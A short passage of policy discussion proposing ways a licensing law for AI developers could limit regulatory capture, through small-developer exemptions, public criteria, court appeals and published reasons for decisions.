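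A licensing law could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, making the licence criteria public and letting companies appeal a refusal in court. It could also require the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions, so that outsiders could check whether it treated the largest companies more leniently than their rivals.
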